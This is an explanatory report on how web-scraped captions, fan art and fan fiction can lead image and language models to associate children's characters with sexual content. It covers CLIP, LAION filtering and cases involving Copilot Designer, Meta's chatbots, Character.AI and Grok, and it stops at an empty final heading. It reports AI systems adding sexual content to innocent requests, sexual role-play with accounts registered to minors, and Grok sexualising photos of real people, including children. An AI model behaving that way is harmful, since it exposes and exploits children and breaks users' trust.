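# How web data links children's characters to sexual content in image and language models

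## What does it mean for a model to link children's characters with sexual content?

Image and language models learn what things look like, and what people call them, from material on the web. Children's characters appear throughout that material, in studio artwork, toy listings and photographs of birthday parties. They also appear in fan content, which is the art, fiction, video and parody that admirers of a franchise make without owning it. Some fan content is sexual. A model trained on web pages learns a character's name, its looks and the settings people have put it in through the same process, which does not distinguish settings that are proper to the character from those that someone invented as a joke.

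A link between a character and sexual content is a statistical association that the model learns from its training data. It can mean that including the character's name in a request makes sexual content more likely in the output, or that the model represents the name and sexual imagery with similar numbers.

### Pictures and captions

The model trains on image-caption pairs, each a picture with some text about it. Software collects hundreds of millions or billions of these pairs from web pages to make a web-scale dataset. The caption is often the alt text, the words a page attaches to an image for people who cannot see it. Alt text may describe the picture, name a product or contain only a file number. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) found that only 15 million of the 100 million photographs in an older collection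 had a title or description in ordinary English.

OpenAI built its own set of 400 million image-text pairs to train CLIP. It used 500,000 search terms, including the names of Wikipedia articles that many people look up, and took up to 20,000 pairs for each term. A cartoon character with a popular Wikipedia article was very probably on that list.

### How CLIP learns from the pairs

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained CLIP, parts of which many later systems have reused, on those pairs. CLIP has two networks: an image encoder, which turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Training adjusts both networks until a picture and its own caption get similar embeddings. The team had first tried training a network to predict the words of each caption, but this was slow because the text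 people write next to pictures varies so much. Switching to the easier task of matching captions to pictures made learning about four times as efficient.

One round of training goes like this. The program takes a batch of N pairs (32,768 in CLIP's case) and runs every picture and every caption through its encoder. It then computes the cosine similarity of every picture with every caption. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles, −1 if they point in opposite directions. A batch of 32,768 gives more than a billion similarities, and only 32,768 of them belong to true pairs. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, compares each true pair with all its rivals. For picture i it is

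loss(i) = −ln [ exp(s(i,i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(s(i,j)/T) ]

where s(i,j) is the similarity of picture i and caption j, the sum runs over all captions in the batch, and T is a "temperature" that sets how sharply differences count. Exchanging pictures and captions gives a matching loss for each caption, and CLIP averages the two.

For example, a batch might include a picture of an imaginary cartoon bear with its own name. Suppose the picture has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption, and of 0.20 and 0.10 to two other captions. At a temperature of 0.07, where CLIP's training starts, the fraction inside the brackets is about 0.77 and the loss is 0.26. If the similarity to the second caption drops from 0.20 to 0.05, the fraction rises to 0.92 and the loss falls to 0.08. After each batch, the program adjusts both encoders slightly to lower the loss, which moves true pairs closer together and false pairs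 further apart.

Any cue that helps pick out the right caption lowers the loss, and the formula contains no information about what the bear is or whom it is for. Suppose parents and bakers post thousands of pictures of birthday cakes with the bear on top, and the captions give the bear's name. Candles and icing then help identify captions with that name, and the embedding of the name shifts towards pictures of parties, even where a caption doesn't mention a cake. Sexual fan art with the bear's name in the caption would shift the embedding towards sexual images in the same way.

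### From words to a picture, and back

CLIP only scores how well a picture and a text fit each other. A text-to-image model makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Much of the research in this field relies on Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download it and alter its parameters. Its design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) divides that design into a text encoder, an autoencoder and a denoising network.

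The autoencoder compresses each training picture into a small grid of numbers and can expand the grid back into a picture. During training, the program adds random noise to the grid, and the denoising network predicts that noise from the noisy grid, the noise level and the encoded caption. The loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction. The network uses the caption through cross-attention, which weighs the caption's words separately for each region of the picture. To make a new picture, the program starts with a grid of pure noise and removes the predicted noise over many steps, and the autoencoder then expands the result.

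Such a system can pick up associations at two points. In Stable Diffusion, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the text encoder has about 123 million parameters and comes pretrained from CLIP, while the denoising network has about 860 million. The text encoder retains whatever CLIP learned from its 400 million image-text pairs. The denoising network learns from Stable Diffusion's own training pairs which pictures go with the encoded words. If the bear's name is associated with parties in both sets of captions, both parts make party images more likely.

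Newer systems differ in some of these respects. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) and *Lens* (2026) each describe an image generator whose text encoder is a general language model. MOSS-Image also trains mostly on captions that a second model wrote after processing the picture. When an image has both kinds of caption, training uses the original web caption only about one time in five. That should weaken the influence of careless alt text, but if the bear is standing next to a cake, a good machine-written caption will still mention the cake. Both systems can also use a language model to add details to a short request. Unrequested details in the picture may therefore come from this step, and someone who has only the finished picture cannot tell which component supplied them.

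A multimodal chatbot works in the other direction, taking in pictures and producing text. *Semantic Consistency of Vision Tokens* (2026) lists its usual parts as an image encoder, a connector and a language model. LLaVA, an early open system introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), multiplies the output of CLIP's image encoder by a learned matrix, so that the language model receives a picture as a series of tokens in the same form as words. Google's Gemma 3 is similar. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3's encoder, a relative of CLIP called SigLIP, divides a picture into 4,096 patches, which are then averaged down to 256 tokens.

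Associations that an image encoder learns from captions can carry over into a chatbot's answers. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) scored pairs of words in 400 million captions by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often two words appear together than chance would predict. The chatbot LLaVA tended to answer "Yes" to questions involving high-scoring pairs, whatever the right answer was. The questions were about everyday objects, not characters or sex.

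### Association, capability and intent

When people say a model "links" two things, they may mean that it associates them, that it can produce them together, or that users are trying to combine them. People regularly confuse these claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

An association is a tendency for one concept to make another more likely, even when nobody asked for the second. In *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024) express it as p(concept | prompt), the probability that a concept appears in a picture given the prompt. They estimate it by generating many pictures from the same prompt and using an object detector to count how many contain the concept. When they asked for a person with a disability, nearly every picture contained a wheelchair, which the prompt had not mentioned. Small changes in wording also shifted the results,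 with a woman appearing in roughly 60% of pictures for "jogging" and a man in about 80% for "running".

The birthday cake fits the same scheme. A researcher could ask a model for pictures of the named bear in a forest, then for pictures of any cartoon bear in a forest, and count how many in each set contain a cake. If 30 in 100 pictures have a cake when the prompt includes the name, and 2 in 100 when it doesn't, the name is making the model add cakes that the prompt didn't request. The second count is essential because the model might add cakes to pictures of every cartoon animal equally often.

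A capability is something a model can do when prompted. A model can have a capability without any association, because of compositional generalisation, the ability to combine concepts it has seen only separately. In *Position*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) trained image models on photographs of people with blonde hair and of people wearing eyeglasses, but left out every photograph that had both. The models could still produce blonde people in eyeglasses if they had trained on enough pictures of each kind. The researchers used hair and glasses as a proxy concept, a harmless stand-in for something that researchers may not lawfully or ethically generate. They worry that a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to combine them without ever having trained on an abusive image.

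The experiment shows that a model may be able to produce a combination even if its training data doesn't contain it. How well glasses serve as a proxy for other combinations is debatable. They sit on top of a face and change little else, so other combinations might be harder for a model to produce.

If an image generator repeatedly produces sexualised pictures of a character when the prompt doesn't ask for them, it has an association between the two and must also be able to combine them. But a model can have that capability without the association. When someone asks for a sexualised picture of a character and gets one, the result doesn't show what the model would produce from the character's name alone.

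Intent belongs to the user, and Creţu and colleagues include it in their definition of misuse, in which an "adversary" wants illegal material and either chooses prompts or alters the model to get it. They measure safety by how much effort the adversary needs. For a parent who wants a picture of the bear for a party invitation, the measure that matters is how often an innocent request goes wrong. A developer might improve only the first measure by blocking every request that contains a sexual word, which would make the adversary's task harder without helping the parent, whose request had no such word.

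### Unprompted sexualisation

Unprompted sexualisation means that a model produces sexualised output in response to a request that contains nothing sexual. This is the most useful sign of an association because the user's intent doesn't explain the output.

An influential study of sexual content in generated images concerns girls and women rather than characters from any franchise. Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, gave neutral descriptions of young people to two image generators and ran an automatic classifier for sexual content on 100 pictures per description. The classifier flagged up to 73% of the pictures of girls from VQGAN-CLIP, an early generator that CLIP steers, and up to 42% of those from Stable Diffusion, but never more than 9% of the pictures of boys. Two of the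 researchers also labelled 200 of the VQGAN-CLIP pictures by hand. The classifier agreed with them fairly well and flagged fewer pictures than either of them did, so the high figures are not simply due to an oversensitive classifier.

Both of those generators are now old. A later study, *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025), again looked at how models depict girls, this time by race, and found smaller, related effects. Human raters judged the clothes of Black girls more revealing than those of white girls, by up to 0.77 points in the generator Playground and up to 0.27 points in Meta's generator.

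Such numbers cannot be used on their own to establish a cause. Captions are one possible cause, and *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) identified another in reward models, which score pictures for quality or likely human preference. Developers use these models to tune a generator or to choose among its outputs. The team left the generators' parameters unchanged and adjusted only the starting noise to raise the score. With a widely used reward model called PickScore, the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual rose by an average of 19% for female subjects and 7% for male subjects. The optimisation caused the increase, since the generators and their training captions stayed the same, but it could only produce pictures that the generators were already able to make. PickScore itself started as a CLIP-type model, so web captions may also indirectly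 influence which pictures it scores highly.

### Real children, fictional minors and children's franchises

Studies in this area also differ in whether they cover real children, fictional minors or children's franchises. Real children are living people under 18. Fictional minors are invented characters under 18, in drawings, animation or prose. A children's franchise is a set of characters and stories made mainly for children, and its characters may be children, adults, animals or objects. These categories can overlap. A schoolgirl in a children's cartoon series is both a fictional minor and part of a franchise, and if a twelve-year-old actress plays her on film, pictures of the character are also pictures of a real child. A talking car created for six-year-olds is part of a franchise but is neither a real child nor a fictional minor.

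The harm depends on who is depicted. Sexualised images of a real child injure that child. An image of a fictional minor may not show an actual child, and countries differ on whether a drawing counts as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). When the character is an adult or an animal, the main concern is that many of the people who ask for it or come across a picture of it will be children.

Researchers define the subject differently, so a result can easily be misapplied to content the study didn't cover. Kale and colleagues consider only photorealistic abuse material. Creţu and colleagues count any depiction of a human under 18 as a child, including paintings and digital art, reasoning that a model can combine what it learns from art with what it learns from photographs. Neither definition covers non-human characters such as a talking car or a cartoon bear.

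Direct evidence that image generators link words to franchise characters comes from a study unrelated to sexual content. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how easily image generators reproduce copyrighted characters. Their 50 test cases include a racing car (Lightning McQueen), a creature (Pikachu) and grown men such as Mario and Batman. The set overlaps heavily with children's franchises but is not limited to them. The generator they studied most closely produced recognisable versions of about 60% of the characters when given their names, and about 48% when given descriptions of about 60 words that left out the name. Even a few generic words could be enough, especially words that often appear with the character's name in web captions.

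Ordinary words from a character's surroundings can lead a model to produce the character, just as the character's name can lead it to produce surroundings such as a birthday cake. This is good evidence that caption statistics tie franchise characters to the words around them. We can only infer that the same holds for sexual fan content from how these models train, since CLIP's loss applies in the same way to a plumber's cap, a cake and a sexual pose.

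## Which cases have been documented in products people use?

Between March 2024 and September 2025, three public disputes involved sexual content and Disney-owned characters in widely used AI products. The products were Microsoft's image generator Copilot Designer, Meta's chatbots and the chatbot service Character.AI. A larger case followed in January 2026, when users of the chatbot Grok posted large numbers of sexualised pictures, mostly of real people, on a social network. The four cases are good evidence of what these products could do but weak evidence of an association between a children's franchise and sexual content, because nobody who brought the Disney cases compared the outputs for a character's name with those for a neutral substitute.

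### Copilot Designer

On 6 March 2024, Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, wrote to the company's board and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, about Copilot Designer. Microsoft had derived the tool from DALL-E 3, an image generator made by its partner OpenAI. Jones told the Associated Press, in an interview published by Fortune (2024), that he considered himself a whistleblower and had already met US Senate staffers.

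Jones's main complaint was that the tool sexualised images without being asked to. He warned of pictures that "add harmful content despite a benign request from the user", as quoted in ABC 17 News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*. For example, he said that when asked for a picture of a car accident, the tool tended to add a sexualised image of a woman. He called such faults "systemic", according to WHDH, and criticised Microsoft for marketing the tool as safe for children.

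If Jones described it accurately, this is a sign of an association. But he reported a tendency rather than a rate, so nobody can compare his result with those for other requests or generators. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator* reports that the outlet's staff also got offensive pictures in their own tests, so the problem was not limited to Jones's account, although "offensive" covers much besides sexual content. The extra content may also have come from a step that expanded the request, not from the generator itself.

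The Disney characters belong to a different part of the complaint. Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content* reports that Jones also managed to make "controversial" pictures of Mickey Mouse and Snow White, and it presents them as a failure of Microsoft's protections against copyright infringement. The pictures show that the tool could draw the characters and put them in scenes Disney would not have approved. Jones's published complaint describes unprompted sexual images of women, but it doesn't support the claim that Copilot Designer sexualised Snow White unasked.

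Most of what is known about Microsoft's response comes from Jones. He told CNBC that he had warned the company in December 2023 and that it refused to withdraw the tool. In January he published his concerns on LinkedIn, then took the post down when Microsoft's lawyers asked him to. The FTC confirmed receiving his letter but would not comment further.

### Meta's chatbots and a princess from *Frozen*

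Meta paid actors up to seven figures for the right to use their voices in its chatbots. One was Kristen Bell, who plays Princess Anna in Disney's *Frozen*. According to people familiar with the deals, Meta promised the actors it would keep their voices out of sexually explicit conversations.

*Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (The Wall Street Journal, April 2025) tested that promise. Over several months, the newspaper's reporters posed as people of different ages in hundreds of conversations with Meta AI, the company's official assistant, and with chatbots that users had created. Both kinds of chatbot engaged in sexual role-play, including with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and chatbots with celebrity voices did so too. In some instances, a chatbot with an actor's voice also talked about romantic encounters as a character the actor had played, including Anna.

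The chatbots did this when the reporters asked them to, so the result shows that they can do it. Later accounts described the result more broadly. The Journal described the encounters in which the chatbots spoke in character as romantic, and the explicit exchange it quoted at length used the voice of the wrestler John Cena speaking as himself. Three days later, a US Senate (2025) letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained of sexually explicit conversations that often used the personas of "celebrities and fictional characters". The Journal had written "in some instances", not "often", and the letter did not separate romantic talk from explicit talk.

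The same tests offer better evidence of unprompted behaviour, though it does not involve franchises. Chatbots moved quickly from imagining a harmless scene, such as a walk on a beach at sunset, to kissing and declarations of desire. A language model might learn this pattern from romantic fiction in its training data. Meta's decisions could also explain it. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the company had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content after Zuckerberg complained that its chatbots were too cautious. Users had also designed some of the chatbots to be sexual. Any of these causes could produce the same words, so a transcript alone does not identify the cause.

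Disney said it had never authorised such use of its characters and had demanded that Meta stop. Meta called the testing manipulative, and its spokesman described the scenario as "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The objection is fair as far as frequency is concerned, because a few hundred chosen conversations can't show how often ordinary users would meet such content. But the testing did find that the chatbots could behave this way, and Meta's staff had reached the same conclusion. One employee had written in an internal note that the assistant would break its rules "within a few prompts" even after a user gave their age as 13. The South Carolina Attorney General (2025), in a letter the following month, put the assistant's users at nearly a billion a month, so even a rare failure would reach many people.

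Meta stopped accounts registered to minors from using Meta AI for sexual role-play and sharply reduced explicit audio in the celebrity voices. Adults could still use romantic role-play. In the last days before publication, the Journal found that Meta AI would often still take part when a user said they were under age, which suggests that the new limits depended on the account's registered age, not on what the user wrote.

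### Character.AI and Disney's letter

Character.AI let people talk to chatbots that played characters. Users created all of those characters, according to the company, so a chatbot that imitated a Disney hero was a kind of fan content. Disney sent the company a cease-and-desist letter in September 2025. MLex's *Disney sends cease and desist letter to Character.AI* (2025) reported the letter on 18 September, and Axios' *Scoop* (2025) published extracts on 30 September.

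Disney's complaint covered chatbots based on its classic films, Pixar, *Star Wars* and Marvel, including some franchises for children and some for older audiences. Disney argued mostly about copyright and trademarks, but also wrote that the chatbots were "known, in some cases, to be sexually exploitive". It based this on tests by two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, which had used accounts registered to children and reported "grooming and sexual exploitation" by chatbots on the service.

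Character.AI told Axios that it had removed the Disney characters, as it did whenever a rights holder asked. The company did not accept or dispute the sexual allegation. It said it hoped to work with studios on "controlled, engaging and revenue-generating experiences" for their fans.

This case comes closest to the subject because children could encounter franchise characters and sexual conversation on the same service. As evidence of an association, it has two weaknesses. First, Disney was preparing a legal claim and had reason to describe the chatbots in the worst terms, and the extracts include no count of its characters that had behaved sexually. Second, a chatbot playing a film hero may turn a conversation sexual for several reasons. The person who created it may have written the role that way, the user may have led it there, or the underlying language model may drift towards romance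 in any role. The model may also have learned from sexual fan fiction that this particular hero appears in such scenes. Only this last explanation involves a learned association with the franchise. Testing the same role under an invented name would help to isolate that association, because the sexual behaviour should become less common if the association contributes to it.

In a complaint against Character.AI filed on 8 January 2026, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) alleged that the company's chatbots exposed children to "unwanted sexual remarks or advances". "Unwanted" suggests that the children had not asked for them, which would make this unprompted sexualisation. The complaint cites press coverage of Disney's letter, but the passage about unwanted remarks concerns the service's chatbots in general. A court would still have to test the allegation.

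Disney's other disputes with AI companies in 2025 add little evidence about this link. Disney and NBCUniversal sued the image generator Midjourney in June, and Disney sued the Chinese company MiniMax in September. Those suits are about copying characters rather than the sexual content associated with them in training data.

### Grok

The case with by far the most data is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI), which works inside the social network X. On 29 December 2025, X users gained a one-click tool for editing any picture on the network, and many used it to undress people or put them in revealing clothes.

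The most widely quoted figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The centre, a campaigning non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 pictures from the 4.6 million that Grok made and posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. It used an AI classifier to find photorealistic, sexualised pictures of people. The centre reports that the classifier had an F1 score of 95%, which combines the share of flagged pictures that were flagged correctly with the share of all sexualised, photorealistic pictures of people that were flagged. Staff also checked by hand that anyone counted as a child was clearly under 18.

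The classifier flagged 12,995 pictures, or 65% of the sample. Of these, 101, or about 0.5% of the sample, appeared to show children. Scaled up to everything Grok had posted, this gives an estimate of about 3 million sexualised pictures, including 23,338 of children. A count of 101 in a random sample has a 95% margin of error of about 20 either way, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 pictures of children. The true number may well be higher, because the reviewers could remove false positives but couldn't restore pictures the classifier had missed, and they left out anyone whose age was doubtful.

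This study also defines "sexualised" broadly, covering underwear, swimwear and similarly revealing clothing as well as sexual positions and situations. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* set the centre's findings beside Musk's reply that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". The centre would count a picture of a child in swimwear, but such a picture would not contradict Musk. Other evidence does conflict with his statement. The Guardian's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reports that analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds abuse material online and has it removed, discovered criminal imagery of children aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok. The people who shared it had boasted that some of it was partly nude.

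None of these headline figures include drawn characters. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026), a security news site's summary of the study, gives a separate estimate of about 9,900 cartoon-style pictures of children, most of them in the style of anime. If that estimate comes from the same sample, it is based on about 43 pictures. An anime-style picture may show a known character or one that a user invented, so the estimate can't show how many pictures involved any particular franchise. It equals about two-fifths of the photorealistic total for children, which suggests that drawings were a substantial part of the problem.

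The centre did not analyse the prompts or the original pictures, so it could not separate edits of real photographs from pictures that Grok made from a description alone, or say how many of the originals were already sexual. When a user uploads a stranger's photograph and asks for fewer clothes, the user has supplied both the person and the sexual idea. The result shows that Grok complied, but not what it would have added unasked.

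Two other groups studied the same surge of Grok images and got different figures because they counted different things. The New York Times (2026) estimated conservatively that at least 41% of the posts, about 1.8 million, contained sexualised pictures of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reported that 53% of more than 20,000 pictures showed people in minimal clothing, and that 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger. The 2% can't be compared directly with the centre's 0.5%, because it includes clothed and unsexualised young people, as well as some 18-year-olds. AI Forensics also collected 50,000 of the requests users had sent to Grok. Researchers could use data like this to study the question of association, by picking out the innocent requests and counting how many produced sexualised pictures.

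X first responded officially on 3 January by blaming users. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) notes that the company threatened to suspend people who prompted Grok for illegal material and announced no changes to Grok. On 9 January X limited the feature to paying users, and on 14 January it added technical restrictions on undressing people. These applied to X, but the separate Grok app reportedly kept altering pictures, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. On 15 January, 29% of the sampled pictures of children were still publicly available on X.

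Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations into whether the pictures broke their laws, and the British government threatened to ban X. In July 2026, *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026) reported that new plaintiffs had joined a suit against SpaceXAI and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. They allege that people used the companies' tools to make sexually explicit images of them as children. Somebody chose these real children as targets, so the suit, like most of the Grok evidence, concerns what the tools can make and what their users intend.

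### Why counts of abuse images don't measure associations

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) publishes the most regular count of AI-generated child sexual abuse images. Its analysts confirmed 6,310 in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 confirmed in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). The monthly rate nearly tripled. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts had recorded age and sex. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives a slightly higher AI total for 2025, 4,586, which was 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded that year.

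Children are also reporting more suspected fake sexual images of themselves. A British removal service received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of these images may come from ordinary editing software rather than AI.

These figures matter for child protection, but they don't show whether models associate children, or children's characters, with sex. A count depends on how many people want such images, how easily their tools produce them and how many of the results analysts find. It can rise steeply even if every model's associations stay the same. The Internet Watch Foundation recorded 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025 (*Harm without limits*, 2026). Demand is unlikely to have grown more than 260-fold in a year. More likely, video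 generators became good enough, and easy enough to use, for people who already wanted such material.

Many offenders also alter open-weight models to produce abuse images. An altered model's output reflects what the offender added, so it is weak evidence of what the original model learned from web captions.

To detect unprompted sexualisation, an observer would need to know the requests as well as the pictures. Suppose one image service receives 10,000 deliberate requests for sexual pictures and fulfils 30% of them, producing 3,000 pictures. A second service refuses every such request but adds sexual content to 1% of 100,000 innocent ones, producing 1,000. An observer who found all these pictures would count three times as many from the first service, even though only the second added sexual content unprompted.

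The IWF's figures are also hard to apply to franchise characters, because its main total covers images realistic enough to pass for photographs. British law also bans sexual drawings of children, but the IWF lists cartoon-style and other non-photographic images separately, and in 2025 it recorded only 81 that were AI-generated. A sexualised picture of a cartoon child would normally belong in that group, and one of a talking car or a grown-up princess might not count at all. Such pictures may be more common than the figure suggests, since it covers only those that analysts came across and judged to be illegal.

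## How does sexualised fan content get into training data?

Sexualised fan content gets into training data without anyone having to choose it, because software copies public web pages in bulk and keeps pictures that have text attached. Many sites ask people to rate adult work when they post it, but the rating is usually attached to the page, and the dataset keeps only the picture's address and alt text. Auditors have found large numbers of sexual captions in these datasets, though none appears to have published a count for children's franchises.

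### What fans make, and why

In *Textual Poachers* (1992), an early academic study of television fans, the media scholar Henry Jenkins listed ten ways fans rewrite a programme, one of which is to make it erotic. Fans also fill in missing scenes, continue the story after its end, move a minor character to the centre, turn a villain into a hero or combine two series. Jenkins thought that fans write out of fascination and frustration, because they love a story that doesn't give them everything they want. Sexual fan fiction often develops a relationship that the original only hinted at.

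Most fan content is not sexual. On the largest English-language fan-fiction archive, authors rate their own work, and more works are rated for general or teenage readers than for adults. Fan art has no central archive, so the sexual share is harder to establish. Much of the sexual work is also lawful. When adults draw or write sexual scenes between adult characters, the main legal question in many countries is copyright. Sexual drawings of child characters raise legal questions beyond copyright, and the law on them varies by country.

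### Elsagate

Some of the people who put children's characters in disturbing scenes are not fans. In 2017, in what became known as "Elsagate", parents and journalists drew attention to many YouTube videos that showed Elsa from *Frozen*, Spider-Man, Peppa Pig and other characters in scenes of injury, kidnapping and sexual suggestion. Some of the videos were crude animations, and others featured adults in costume. Bright thumbnails and nursery-rhyme music attracted young children, and some of the videos reached the YouTube Kids app. That November, YouTube closed more than 50 channels and removed thousands of videos.

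Many of the makers probably wanted advertising money. The writer James Bridle, whose essay that month drew wide attention to the videos, described titles that were little more than strings of popular search words. Bridle could not tell how much of the production was automatic. Such titles name the character whatever happens in the video, so they could easily link a character's name to a disturbing scene.

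A video can affect an image model only if a web page shows a still from it with alt text. No published audit appears to have counted Elsagate stills in an image dataset. Elsagate shows that people produced such material in bulk, but it is weak evidence that image models trained on it.

### From an upload to a training pair

Suppose a fan draws an adults-only picture of an imaginary cartoon bear and posts it to an art site with a title, tags and a rating. Whether the picture reaches a training dataset depends on how the site enforces the rating. If only logged-in members can see adult work, the picture probably won't be collected, because many training datasets start from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived the public web since 2007 and states that its crawler does not log in to any website.

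A warning screen keeps a picture from crawlers only if the site withholds the picture until the visitor agrees. If the site sends the whole page and covers it with a warning, the crawler still receives the picture's address. A label such as "mature" beside the picture doesn't block the crawler either. A site can also use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. Common Crawl, which collects about three billion pages per crawl, says its crawler follows this file.

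Other people may also repost the picture on blogs and pinboards, usually without its rating. Willison's *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion* describes a tool for searching 12,096,835 captions from that model's training data. The writer Andy Baio used it to count where the pictures came from, and *Stable Diffusion is creative Napalm and I love it* quotes his figures: Pinterest supplied 8.5% of the pictures, WordPress blogs 6.8%, and a large site for amateur artists about 0.6%, or 67,000. Fan art may therefore enter a dataset more often through reposts on general sites than from the site where the artist rated it.

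A picture also needs alt text, which excludes a lot of fan art because people seldom write any when they post on social networks. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, cite a study of 9.2 million tweets in which only 0.1% had it. Gallery sites often generate alt text from the title, so it includes the bear's name but not the picture's rating. Site owners have another reason to put names there. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) explain in *Who's in and who's out?* that search engines rely on alt text to interpret pictures, and that many sites write it to attract visitors rather than to describe the picture.

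Some sites put a machine-readable adult rating in a page's code for search engines, and this rating can remain available after the page is crawled. Common Crawl's metadata files list each page's title, links and "meta" tags, which is where such a rating would normally be. At this stage, a dataset builder could still look up the rating and drop the picture.

The German non-profit LAION built LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs that supplied much of Stable Diffusion's training data. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe the process in *LAION-5B*. Their software read the metadata files and picked out every image with alt text. It detected the language of the text, downloaded the image, and dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image data. For each pair in the final dataset, LAION published an identifier, the image's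 address, the text, the image's dimensions, a similarity score, and scores from two automatic detectors, one for sexual content and one for watermarks. LAION did not include a field for the site's own content rating, so even a machine-readable rating was lost at this stage.

The software deleted English pairs whose picture and text had a CLIP similarity score below 0.28, and other pairs that scored below 0.26. This removed around 90% of some 50 billion pairs. A sexual picture with an accurate sexual caption would score well on this test. A sexual drawing captioned only with a famous character's name might also score well, since CLIP has probably learned what the character looks like.

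CLIP's scores for how well captions match images are biased. Birhane and colleagues used CLIP to score two captions for a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins. The caption that correctly described an astronaut with the American flag scored 0.28, while one that called her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. LAION's earlier dataset, LAION-400M, had a cut-off of 0.3, which would have excluded the accurate caption and kept the demeaning one.

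LAION's detector for sexual content gives each picture a new rating, which it estimates from the image alone, without using any rating from the artist or site. It flagged 3% of LAION-5B. Schuhmann and colleagues kept and tagged those pictures to encourage research on dataset curation, and left developers to decide whether to train on them. They recommended the dataset for academic research only.

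Other builders remove sexual material before they publish. The makers of CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs for a research competition called DataComp, used classifiers to discard explicit images and text. Hong and colleagues then took about 400,000 random pairs from what remained and looked up their source websites in a commercial database. They found that 4,104 pairs, about 1%, came from sites that the database classed as unsuitable for work, a category that covers extremism and violence as well as pornography. At that rate, the whole collection would contain about 130 million such pairs. The researchers read the captions of the 4,104 pairs and found that 211 were sexually explicit. Five of the explicit captions had words suggesting that the person was young, and the team chose not to look at those images.

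Only 11 of the 211 explicit captions (5%) passed CommonPool's similarity filter, compared with 30% of all pairs. This is probably because the classifiers had already removed many of the explicit pictures, so the explicit captions still in the pool often belonged to harmless pictures they didn't match. The low pass rate probably doesn't apply to LAION-5B, whose sexual pictures were still in place when its similarity filter ran.

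### Fan fiction and language models

Stories can enter training data more directly than images because they need neither a picture nor alt text. The Organization for Transformative Works' *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive* confirms that Common Crawl had copied works from its fan-fiction archive. In December 2022 the organisation added code to request that Common Crawl stop, but it could not remove works from existing datasets. It told authors that limiting a work to registered users should give some protection.

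It is harder to say how much of the archive language models have trained on. Gizmodo put the archive at 32 billion words in 2019 and reported that most or all of them were in the Common Crawl data behind OpenAI's GPT models. But *Fanlore's AI Generated Content*, an article on a fan-written wiki, cites a Washington Post analysis that found only 8.2 million tokens from the archive in C4, a text dataset that Google made from Common Crawl. A token is a word or part of one, so C4 had less than a thousandth of the archive. C4's makers used a single month's crawl and deleted pages containing words on a blocklist, which would have removed many sexual stories that a developer who filtered less would have kept.

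Fans have also found signs of their work in what models write. In December 2022, a Reddit user gave the AI writing tool Sudowrite a sentence containing the first name "Steve" and some conventions of a fan-fiction genre. According to Fanlore, the tool continued the story with characters called Tony and Bucky, who appear with Steve Rogers in Marvel's superhero films. These characters are adults, and the experiment was informal. But the genre's conventions come from fans, not Marvel, so fan fiction or writing about it is the obvious source of the connection.

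Web crawling is no longer the only way fan content can enter training data. Fanlore also reports that in 2025 someone copied entire fan archives and uploaded them as datasets, and that in 2024 the owner of a blogging network popular with fans was negotiating to license users' posts to OpenAI and Midjourney. A platform that licenses posts could include its content ratings, while an anonymous copier has less reason to keep those ratings accurate.

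### What the LAION-400M audit found

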